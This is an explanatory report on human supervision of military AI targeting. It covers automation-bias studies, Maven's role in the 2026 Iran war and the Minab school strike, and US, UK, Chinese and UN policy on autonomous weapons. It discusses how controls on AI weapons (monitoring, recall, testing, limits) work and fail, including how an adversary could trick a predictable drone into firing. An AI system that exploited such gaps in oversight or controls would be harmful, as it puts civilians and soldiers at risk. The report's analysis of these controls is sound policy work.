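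### Measuring automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Horowitz and Kahn studied it in an experiment, published in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly planes from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tails. In each of ten test rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden plane. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which was randomly correct or incorrect, and could change their answer.

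People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the rate varied with their background in AI, a measure that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background, rose to a peak of 25 per cent as background increased, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI. But changing an answer is often right, so these rates show how much people relied on the algorithm, not how often it misled them.

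In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Across all the easier rounds with the algorithm's advice, including those in which it was right, the cadets switched to its wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of rounds and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. When the algorithm was wrong, the estimates are 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences such as age and performance in practice rounds.

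The cadets also paid more attention than the public did to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6 per cent when testing was still under way. The public hardly distinguished between the two.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This probably overstates algorithm aversion, because the trials seem to include rounds in which cadets already agreed with the correct advice and had nothing to change. Each cadet had five easier rounds, each with a four in nine chance of algorithmic advice. Counting every such round would give about 524 trials across all cadets, close to the paper's 516.

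The low rate of automation bias among cadets is encouraging, but the test gave them advantages that a supervisor may not have. They saw the plane themselves and committed to an answer before hearing the algorithm's. An officer who opens a target file that software has already filled in may see the software's conclusion first. The test also couldn't detect cases where someone misses a danger because the software raised no alarm.

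Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They recommend testing mid-career and senior officers, but no such test seems to be public yet. They also cite a review that found people make more automation bias errors when software is nearly always right. Better software may therefore make supervisors worse at catching its remaining mistakes.

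### Maven and the Iran war

American officers supervised targeting software on a much larger scale in the 2026 war on Iran. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, and it can suggest targets, rank them and recommend weapons. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), Claude's part in Maven is to scan and summarise documents. Maven is a decision-support system under human authority, not an autonomous weapon (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

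Maven helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Officers may have had longer than that to review each target, because teams could work in parallel and staff had prepared many of the targets long before the war. The number of teams is not public, but if there were 20, each would have had nearly 29 minutes per target. Steven Feldstein, a former American official quoted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), considers the time for review "exceedingly small".

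Early reports claimed that Israeli officers approved recommendations from Israel's Lavender targeting system in about 20 seconds each. Israel rejects that account, and Kahn and colleagues think it was probably wrong.

The US commander in the region credited AI with reducing some processes from hours or days to seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Kahn and colleagues report that, before the war, 20 people in one American unit used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Using fewer staff saves a lot of work, but it also leaves fewer people who might notice a mistake.

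An invented example shows why the pace matters. Suppose that 1 per cent of proposed targets are wrong and reviewers catch 80 per cent of those. With 100 proposals a day, an average of 0.2 wrong strikes get through. With 1,000 proposals a day and the same staff, reviewers might catch only 40 per cent, letting six wrong strikes through, 30 times as many. If better software halved the error rate, three would get through each day, 15 times as many as with 100 proposals and the older software.

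### The school in Minab

An American missile hit the school in Minab on the first day of the war, while children were in class. O'Connor counts 120 children among the dead, while Iranian state media reported 168, according to Egypt Independent.

The outdated record treated the school as part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base less than 100 yards away. An Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, found that a wall had separated the two by 2016. The school also had its own website.

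The first detailed explanation of the strike was human error. In March, former officials told Albergotti that the compound had probably come from a target list the United States had built over decades. Reviewers would have looked at it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had compared new images with old ones, they might have noticed the wall and the separate entrance. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this error, since even an internet search would have found the school.

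The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. The analyst's note went unseen because the military's systems were not connected. The Decoder also writes that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That may be true of the campaign as a whole, but it doesn't show that Claude proposed the school, and Albergotti's account suggests the site was already on a list.

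In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cited three CNN sources who said that the military's target-development platform contained alerts to recheck old intelligence. Senior officials reportedly ignored them for "expediency".

By September, leaked accounts of the official explanation also included AI. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly found three contributing causes: outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system. The headline overstates those findings, which don't single out the software.

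Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). In June, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Amodei also said a human makes the final decision.

Investigators gave their findings on the Iran school strike to the regional command in April, according to Egypt Independent. Members of Congress demanded in July that the Pentagon release them, as Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not published them.

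The competing explanations are largely compatible. People probably created the outdated record and failed to correct it, and officers working at high speed then relied on a system that presented the building as a target. If CNN's sources are right, the software flagged the problem. In that case, the supervisors had authority and a warning but no independent information about the building, and the pressure to keep up the pace discouraged them from looking for it. This interpretation is based on leaks, and the full findings could change it.

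Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. AI that copies existing tasks can speed up such errors. Militaries rarely ask for features that help prevent civilian harm, so companies rarely build them. By November, Palantir was promoting its products partly on civilian protection, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

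Whether such tools would help is an open question. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early use of AI targeting in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Harm increased, but this could have had other causes, so it doesn't prove that the software made strikes more dangerous.

### How much a flawed supervisor can still prevent

A supervisor doesn't have to be very good to be worth having. The border drone's detector flagged 95 hostile contacts and 495 harmless ones. Suppose an officer with a clear view of the trucks stops 60 per cent of the attacks on harmless contacts and wrongly stops 10 per cent of those on hostile ones. The officer prevents 297 wrong attacks and lets about ten hostile trucks go. With the crisis penalties of 50 for a wrong attack and 4 for sparing a hostile truck, the officer avoids 14,850 in penalties and incurs about 40. An officer who stops only 5 per cent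 of attacks, whatever the target, prevents about 25 wrong ones.

People can also notice things that nobody thought to build into the software. Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, argues this from his own mistake in a 2009 battle in Afghanistan, which he describes in *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026). Twenty hours into the fighting, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team seemed to point to approaching enemy fighters. He authorised his soldiers to fire, and two American Rangers were wounded.

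Ramos thinks software might have helped by pointing out contradictions, but he still wants a person to decide in close combat. He argues that a machine can calculate probabilities but can't judge what a figure in a window intends. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work over the open ocean or in other uncluttered places. His own case supports using software to question human decisions at least as well as it supports keeping a human in charge, because he had authority and several sources of information and was still wrong.

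### When the supervisor only takes the blame

A supervisor who can't realistically stop an attack may still be held responsible for it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for this. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion forum, describes a hypothetical commander who receives a target recommendation from an ally's AI model at 2:47 am, with a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to approve the strike, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to give advice. Neither built the model or can fully examine its reasoning, and the commander has never met the people who supplied the intelligence behind the recommendation. The commander is still responsible under Australian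 law.

Removing the supervisor would not solve this problem, since even fewer people would be able to refuse. The Cove suggests requiring a second person's approval for riskier strikes, flagging recommendations based on doubtful data, and having the legal officer ask whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful. The last suggestion would do the most to make a nominal supervisor a real one. But all three take time, which an army that wants 1,000 strikes a day may not allow.

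An army can't tell from approval rates alone whether officers are checking the software's proposals. If they approve 990 out of 1,000, the software may be excellent or the officers may not be checking. The army could find out by slipping known errors into exercises and counting how many the officers catch. Lewis also wants militaries to assess the effects of their strikes afterwards, because otherwise they can't tell whether their tools are making things better or worse.

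Even good supervisors who check one target at a time can miss a mistake in the campaign as a whole. Feldstein says that systems like Maven help generate as many valuable targets as possible, but don't address whether more strikes bring strategic success. American and Israeli forces struck about 13,000 targets in the first weeks of the war. By July, O'Connor reports, the American commander had told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Iran was still attacking US forces in late November. A reviewer could have judged every target correctly without having to ask whether striking it would help end the war.

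## How a military can bind its weapons to strategic intent

Once the shelling stops, the border army will want its drones back on patrol without another attack like the one on the gun truck. A better supervisor would help. The army also decides what it asks engineers to build, how it tests the result, what each drone may do on a given night and what happens after a mistake. None of these controls covers every cause of drones departing from strategic intent. The main causes are training labels from people who don't know the border, rewards that leave out politics, conditions unlike the training data, and orders that change after training.

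### Before the first patrol

A weapon starts as a written requirement. The border army probably asked for a drone that could recognise armed vehicles and defend itself, and got one. It could also have required the drone never to fire at a crewed vehicle just to save itself. A reward that leaves out politics is easiest to correct in the requirement, because engineers haven't trained anything yet. But a requirement fails if its writers, often working years before a crisis, don't foresee the situation that matters, or if they write something vague like "avoid escalation", which engineers can't measure.

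Documenting the data and the model helps with labelling problems and distribution shift. A useful record includes where the images came from, who labelled them, what share of the contacts was hostile and how serious the engineers assumed each kind of error to be. The record helps only if someone reads it, and a contractor who built on a civilian model may not know enough to write one.

Testing measures how often the drone makes mistakes, but rare mistakes take many trials to find. If the drone wrongly attacks a harmless truck with probability p, the chance of seeing no wrong attack in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 0.05 after about 3/p trials, so the army needs about that many trials without a wrong attack to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below p. Three hundred such trials show only that the rate is probably below 1 per cent. Since 9,900 of every 10,000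 border contacts are harmless, that could still mean up to 99 wrong attacks per 10,000 contacts. Showing that the number is probably below ten would take about 3,000 trials without a wrong attack.

Those trials reveal a distribution shift only if they resemble conditions on the border, with farm traffic and soldiers who try to fool the drone as the neighbour might. Even then, the attack on the gun truck would have passed a test of whether the drone followed its own rules.

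In a legal review, lawyers check whether an army can use the weapon lawfully, for example whether the weapon can tell soldiers from civilians. This may expose bad labels, such as a data set with no category for civilians. The review can only be as reliable as the test results the lawyers receive. A legal review would not have stopped the drone from firing at the truck, because returning fire in self-defence can be lawful even when a government strongly wants to avoid it.

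A senior official reviews the earlier checks before deciding whether to approve the weapon, and may be the first person in the process to know what ministers are trying to achieve. That official could ask why a replaceable drone needs to defend itself. Approval becomes a formality if the official only confirms that the paperwork is complete, or approves the weapon in general without being told about its use at the border.

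### Limits on each patrol

Before launch, a commander can limit the area, the time, the types of target and the number of attacks. These limits restrict the damage when the classifier is wrong. They are also the best available way to respond to a change of orders, because an officer can change them quickly.

The border army let its drone fire up to two kilometres beyond the line. If the army had confined attacks to its own side, the drone could not have fired at the truck, whatever the classifier's score. A list of permitted targets that included other drones but no crewed vehicles would have had the same effect, and under either rule the army would at worst have lost the drone.

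A limit on the number of attacks can stop an exchange from growing, though it would not have saved the four soldiers. The limit has to apply to the whole force, because 40 drones that may each attack once can still make 40 attacks in a night. Drones without a radio link can't keep track of a shared limit, so the army would have to divide it up before launch, for instance by arming only three of the 40.

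Limits fail when a drone miscalculates its position, for example because the neighbour is interfering with satellite navigation. They also fail when a commander copies the settings from the last operation out of habit, or widens them because the drones keep returning without having attacked anything.

### Once the drones are in the air

Monitoring can reveal that conditions differ from the training data, sometimes before anyone gets hurt. Suppose the army first flies its drones over the border unarmed. At the front, where half of all contacts were hostile, the detector flagged half of everything it saw. On the border it flags only 590 contacts in 10,000, or 5.9 per cent. Engineers can estimate the new base rate, b, from the flagged share, f, without knowing which contacts were really hostile. The detector flags 95 per cent of hostile contacts and 5 per cent of harmless ones, so

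f = 0.95b + 0.05(1 − b), which gives b = (f − 0.05) / 0.90

With f at 0.059, b is 0.01, so the engineers would learn that only about one contact in a hundred is hostile. This estimate is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If that rate were really 6 per cent on the border, the drones would flag 6.9 per cent of contacts and the engineers would put the base rate at about 2 per cent, twice the true figure. With either estimate, they could still see that the drone's scores were far too high. Monitoring won't reveal that ministers have changed their minds, because that doesn't change the drone's data.

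A military can recall weapons it has already launched when its orders change, provided the recall gets through. Suppose each drone flies for an hour and the army launches them at even intervals. If ministers order a halt while the neighbour is jamming the link, the drones already in the air can go on attacking for another 30 minutes on average, and for an hour at worst. The army could instead make each drone's permission to attack expire ten minutes after its last contact with headquarters, which would cut the worst case to ten minutes.

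The drawback is that the neighbour can disarm the whole patrol by jamming it for ten minutes. On a quiet border the army can accept this, because a disarmed drone can still take pictures. An army losing ground at the front would probably refuse to use drones that the enemy could disarm this way.

### After an incident or an update

Incident reports can uncover any of the four causes of drift, although usually only after something has gone wrong. Near misses are the most useful because they do no harm. If a drone identifies a tractor as a target with a score of 0.93 and holds fire only because the tractor is outside its area, engineers can correct the error before another drone encounters a tractor inside its area. Reporting fails when soldiers expect blame, or when a drone with no link is destroyed along with its records. It also fails when the form covers only malfunctions, which would exclude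 the attack on the gun truck.

Updates can invalidate earlier testing, because retraining a model to fix one error may introduce others. If 3,000 trials take eight weeks and engineers send out new software every two weeks, the drones will always fly with a version nobody has fully tested. The army could slow the updates, or run each new version overnight on a fixed set of recorded scenes. It should withhold some of the scenes from the engineers, who might otherwise fit the model to the test.

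| Control | What it usually addresses | What would make it address escalation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requirements | Reliability | Scenes in which ministers would want the drone to hold fire |
| Documentation | Reliability | A plain statement of the error costs, for ministers to compare with their own |
| Testing | Reliability | Trials scored on whether the government would have wanted the attack |
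| Legal review | Lawfulness | Very little, since lawful attacks can escalate |
| Approval | Lawfulness and reliability | A reviewer who knows the political aims of the mission |
| Limits on area, time, targets and attacks | Lawfulness and escalation | Officers who reset them when the aims change |
| Monitoring | Reliability | An official who watches the politics as engineers watch the data |
| Recall | Escalation | A link that survives jamming, or permission that expires |
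| Incident reports | Lawfulness and reliability | Reports on lawful attacks that leaders did not want |
| Retesting | Reliability | New tests when the political situation changes, even if the software has not |

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's 2023 directive contains a version of most of these controls. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase with no agreed definition. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon, the surroundings and the time available. The 2023 revision kept this wording (CNAS, 2023).

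The Department of Defense must test weapons in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries", meaning opponents who change their methods to defeat the weapon. Before a weapon is fielded, the tests must show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Somebody must then monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use, and the weapon needs more testing if a change could lead to unintended attacks. This requirement covers the move from the front line to the border quite well.

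The duty to break off an attack or ask an operator for input applies whenever a weapon can't keep within limits "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A drone cut off by jamming can't ask an operator, so it has to break off. Read broadly, this duty would have protected the four soldiers, because the commander's government did not want them dead. But the drone could only check whether the attack was within its settings, and the attack was.

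Most autonomous weapons need two senior reviews. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The reviewers verify, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that testing is adequate, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. They are not required to consider how another government might react to an attack, although the under secretary for policy could raise the question.

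### Exemptions and waivers

The directive exempts four groups of weapons from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the military intends them to select targets alone
- supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at equipment
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, again only against equipment
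- weapons that apply non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, to equipment

If the border drone belonged to the United States and had an operator who could stop it, it might be exempt from senior review as a weapon defending an uncrewed vehicle. Lawyers could disagree about whether the exemption applied, because the truck could be considered equipment but had four soldiers in it. The exemption makes good sense for a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, because nobody is aboard them, but much less sense for a weapon on a border.

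An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. A change in what the government wants is not one of these triggers, so the border drone could keep its approval even after a wrong attack became fifty times as harmful.

In urgent cases the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but the waiver does not cover the separate duty to test. Congress's defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about any waiver within 30 days, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, a database entry with the text of the law. The requirement also applies to waivers under any directive that replaces the current one.

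The effect of the senior review is hard to judge. In 2019 the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet needed it, according to Breaking Defense. Lauren Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, saw no sign by March 2023 that this had changed. The exemptions may have covered everything the military wanted. Developers may also have avoided autonomy to avoid the review. A former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the directive argues in War on the Rocks that many people in the department wrongly believed it banned autonomous weapons, and that this belief created barriers. Human Rights Watch (2023), by contrast, calls the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

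The directive also leaves a gap because it applies to weapon systems, which officers usually take to mean the drone or missile itself. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software which combines sensor data, picks targets and assigns drones to them should count too, because it increasingly does the selecting. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that when AI identifies and recommends targets, people have less time to intervene, so their approval may not amount to control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The directive would also not cover a language model whose advice led officers to lower the border drone's firing threshold.

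### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gives the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires annual reviews after that. The memorandum's main purpose is to speed up AI adoption. It blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment.

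The memorandum still requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to "take corrective action as needed", and steerability as the ability to shape a system's behaviour towards given objectives. Both would help the border government if someone gives the system the right objectives. The memorandum also calls for standard testing methods within 120 days and for an AI test range, if Congress funds it. It also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or alter a system the military relies on, which is relevant to the contract limits that AI companies have sought.

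Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later. He doubted that 90 days left enough time to analyse how the changes might endanger American troops. He warned of attacks on friendly forces and on civilians in countries that host American bases. After such an attack, the host might restrict the use of its bases or airspace, which would give an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into carrying one out. He asked six questions, including whether the Pentagon had assessed this danger and whether it briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory.

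A predictable weapon is easier to test, but it is also easier to trick into firing. At the border, if the neighbour learned that the drones always fire at a truck that aims a gun at them, a faction that wanted the talks to fail could send such a truck on Wednesday night.

The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. Just Security described the update as pending in late July, and by early December no revised directive seems to have become public. The Pentagon may have issued one without publishing it, although it cleared the 2023 version for release. It has generally been reluctant to discuss how it applies the policy, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. For now, outsiders can judge only the 2023 text, and public documents don't show whether a new version would weaken the tests Gallego wanted to protect.

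### What Congress may add

An administration can easily change a directive but not a law. The annual defence act is the obvious place for a law on autonomous weapons. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the 2027 act on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). Six days later, its Senate counterpart finished a draft that included a detailed framework for autonomous weapons.

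According to Arms Control Today, the Senate committee's draft would put the existing review process into law and spell out what human judgment requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and end its attack. The weapon would need fail-safe mechanisms for taking manual control and would have to send its controllers adequate data. The military would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology.

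In the border example, these records would show the image of the truck, the score the model gave it, the firing threshold and the settings in force. That is enough to reconstruct what happened, but not to explain why the model gave that score. The duty to allow supervision is harder to apply. Read strictly, it would rule out any drone that keeps attacking after losing its link. If supervision only has to be possible while the link works, the duty would allow drones like the ones Ukraine reportedly tested near Bakhmut.

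The draft would also create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, so that one army unit could learn from another's incidents, such as the one involving the tractor. The attack on the gun truck was lawful, so it would belong in the repository only if the commanders responsible were willing to call it unintended.

The strictest provision would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It addresses the worst kind of escalation, but governments were already reluctant to automate that decision. The draft leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons.

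On 8 December the House committee released a final text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It has sections on deputy directors for operational testing, an alternative route for testing some programmes, and requirements for autonomy in uncrewed surface vessels. The Senate committee's framework does not appear in any of the section titles on research and testing, although it could be elsewhere in the 4,110-page bill. The act was not yet law that evening. Smith (2026) reports in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* that the House Rules Committee planned to take up the bill the next day, while the Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including money to keep the government open.

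### Fewer testers and a new command

The Senate committee's draft would make the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions. The Director's office judges whether new weapons work when ordinary troops use them, and under Directive 3000.09 it already sets standards for testing and for monitoring after fielding. Yet the Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. If the cost of a test stayed the same, the office could do about a third as much work while the number of autonomous weapons grew.

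Other parts of the military also test weapons, so testing can continue with a smaller office, but those testers tend to belong to the services that want the weapon. An independent tester is more likely to insist on the 3,000 trials when the programme is late.

Funding for the weapons themselves, by contrast, has been increasing. CSIS reports that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body set up in late 2025, started with $225 million, and that the 2027 budget request sought about $54 billion for it.

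On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. According to Vincent, an internal memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating under a four-star officer, and the Pentagon intends to send the officer's name to the president by 7 January. A command of this kind needs authority from Congress, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

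The memo describes the command's mission as building drones rapidly, cheaply and in large numbers. A single headquarters could improve several controls, for example by collecting incident reports from every service and holding back all drones of a type after one bad attack. It could also spread one faulty update across the whole force in a day. The outcome will depend on whether the command has testers and political advisers with the power to slow it down, and the published mission mentions neither.

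### British and Chinese policy

In 2022, Britain's Ministry of Defence said it opposes weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", but accepts that people can sometimes provide this by setting a weapon's limits beforehand instead of watching it in real time. In practice this is close to the American standard and has the same weakness, because an officer who sets a two-kilometre limit counts as involved even if nobody told the officer about the talks.

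China has published less about how its armed forces test or approve weapons. In a 2022 paper for talks at the United Nations, it listed five features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon, including that nobody can stop it once it has started and that it learns in ways people did not expect. It defined acceptable weapons as those that people can suspend at any time. Taken literally, that definition puts recall ahead of every other control and rules out a drone whose link has been jammed. But if a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, the list excludes almost no weapon that an army would want to buy. The paper also does not cover what a Chinese commander must do before launching an autonomous weapon.

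### The price of waiting

People who want fewer checks argue that delay also kills, because troops under drone attack need defences now and must go without them during reviews. In October 2026 Hegseth issued a directive to speed up work on weapons against drones. A spokesperson for the responsible task force rejected "slow-moving bureaucracy" in the face of a fast-moving threat (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A corrected version of the guidance, issued in November, is meant to reform the Pentagon's long approval processes for buying and fielding such weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

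CSIS makes the broader case for autonomous weapons. One reason is the danger to crews and the effort needed to rescue them. After Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the rescue of its two crew members involved 155 aircraft. The researchers also fear that the United States will fall behind, since Russia learns from every autonomous attack in Ukraine, and they write that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". They are less clear about how far behind the United States is, describing Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems but also stating that nobody has fielded a drone that does the whole job alone.

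Whether to wait depends on what the weapon is for. Suppose that fielding it now would save L lives a week and that testing takes T weeks. Suppose also that testing has a probability p of finding a defect that would otherwise kill H people. Testing first saves more lives if

p × H > L × T

Suppose a new defence would save two lives a week at a base under nightly drone attack. Testing it for ten weeks would mean 20 more deaths. If the tests have a one in ten chance of finding a defect that would kill 50 people, they save five lives on average, so the base should get the weapon at once. On a border where the army loses perhaps one soldier a year on crewed patrols, a ten-week delay would mean about 0.2 more deaths. The same tests would still save five lives, even before counting the risk of war, so there the army should test first. These figures are invented, but the two cases differ so much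 that the conclusion would hold even if the figures were far off.

The American directive already makes some allowance for speed by exempting supervised defensive weapons from senior review and allowing waivers in emergencies. The weapons with the strongest case for speed therefore already face the lightest review, but that case has limits even for them. Patriot batteries were defensive weapons with human crews, and they killed three allied airmen in 2003.

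Haste can also weaken deterrence. If Gallego is right that the United States could lose a base or the use of an ally's airspace over one bad incident, the loss might outweigh several months' lead in drones. As a remedy, CSIS proposes experimenting with autonomy in American exercises and analyzing each one carefully afterward. This supports testing earlier and more often, which few people who worry about untested weapons would oppose.

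The border army can do this at little expense by flying the drones unarmed for ten weeks and recording every contact at which they would have fired. Officials who know the government's aims can then mark the attacks they would not have wanted.

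## What agreements between states can do

The border army can learn a lot by flying its own drones unarmed, but it has no control over the automatic battery on the other side of the border. An agreement with the neighbour could cover both the drones and the battery. It could remove some weapons from the border, set standards for how both armies test and use the rest, or settle in advance what the two sides do when something goes wrong.

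A ban prevents incidents by keeping autonomous weapons out of service before a crisis begins. Standards of conduct make mistakes less common, and arrangements for handling incidents are meant to limit the military response when mistakes still happen. Diplomats have worked mostly on bans and restrictions, mainly to protect civilians. No government seems to be negotiating an incidents agreement for autonomous weapons.

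### The talks in Geneva

The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014.

In 2023 states told a group of experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). An instrument here means any agreed text, binding or not. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. A week later its chair presented the report to a preparatory meeting. An automatic transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, shows that governments were pleased with the result but divided over the next step.

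The states had at least agreed on what they meant by a lethal autonomous weapon. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, describes one in much the same way as the Pentagon's directive.

The report also takes a two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the July draft prohibited using a weapon if nobody could anticipate and limit the effects of its attacks as humanitarian law requires. For other autonomous weapons, the draft required human judgement and control, realistic testing and adequate predictability. A drone sent to search a city for anything warm would probably be prohibited, while a ship's gun that shoots down missiles would only be regulated.

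The final report is weaker than the draft. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, and Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on how people should exercise control. France listed unresolved issues, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission settings. Both matter a great deal when engineers update a drone's software every two weeks.

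### What the November conference decided

The review conference met from 16 November to decide whether to start negotiating. The United States, Russia and Israel argued that existing humanitarian law was enough. The United States favours guidelines and had proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia had told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. At the same meeting, China supported further development of rules and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone, but did not say whether the rules should be binding.

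European governments were split. Austria, Belgium and Ireland were among the seven states that led the push for a binding protocol. Britain, France and Germany proposed negotiations that would leave the legal status of the outcome open. The Red Cross wanted talks on binding rules to begin in 2027.

Campaigners' figures for support differ because they measure different things. According to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, lists 130 countries that favour a binding instrument. At the conference, the coalition counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it, according to the legal news site JURIST. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) said that just over 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text.

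Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, describes the negotiations in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had clear majority support at the start of the week. By 2 a.m. on Saturday, the proposal was only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the other phrase had been removed.

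The experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Their mandate no longer mentions the two-tier approach, which separates weapons the law forbids from those it only regulates. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, still expects them to make that distinction, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

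Russia and the United States kept their veto over binding rules, which partly supports Løvold's conclusion that they got what they had sought. But the United States had asked for a five-year mandate and a non-binding text, while the agreed mandate allows two years and leaves a binding protocol possible.

Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one outside the convention. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* predicted in February that a weak mandate would bring loud calls to go through the UN General Assembly, which does not need consensus. Governments wrote the 1997 landmine ban outside the convention. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left because of the threat from Russia. An autonomous weapons treaty made the same way might restrain many armies, but not the navies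 most likely to meet near Taiwan.

### Protecting civilians and limiting escalation

The Red Cross wants to add two rules to the experts' text. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The other would limit other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank remains a military object, but a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon finds it.

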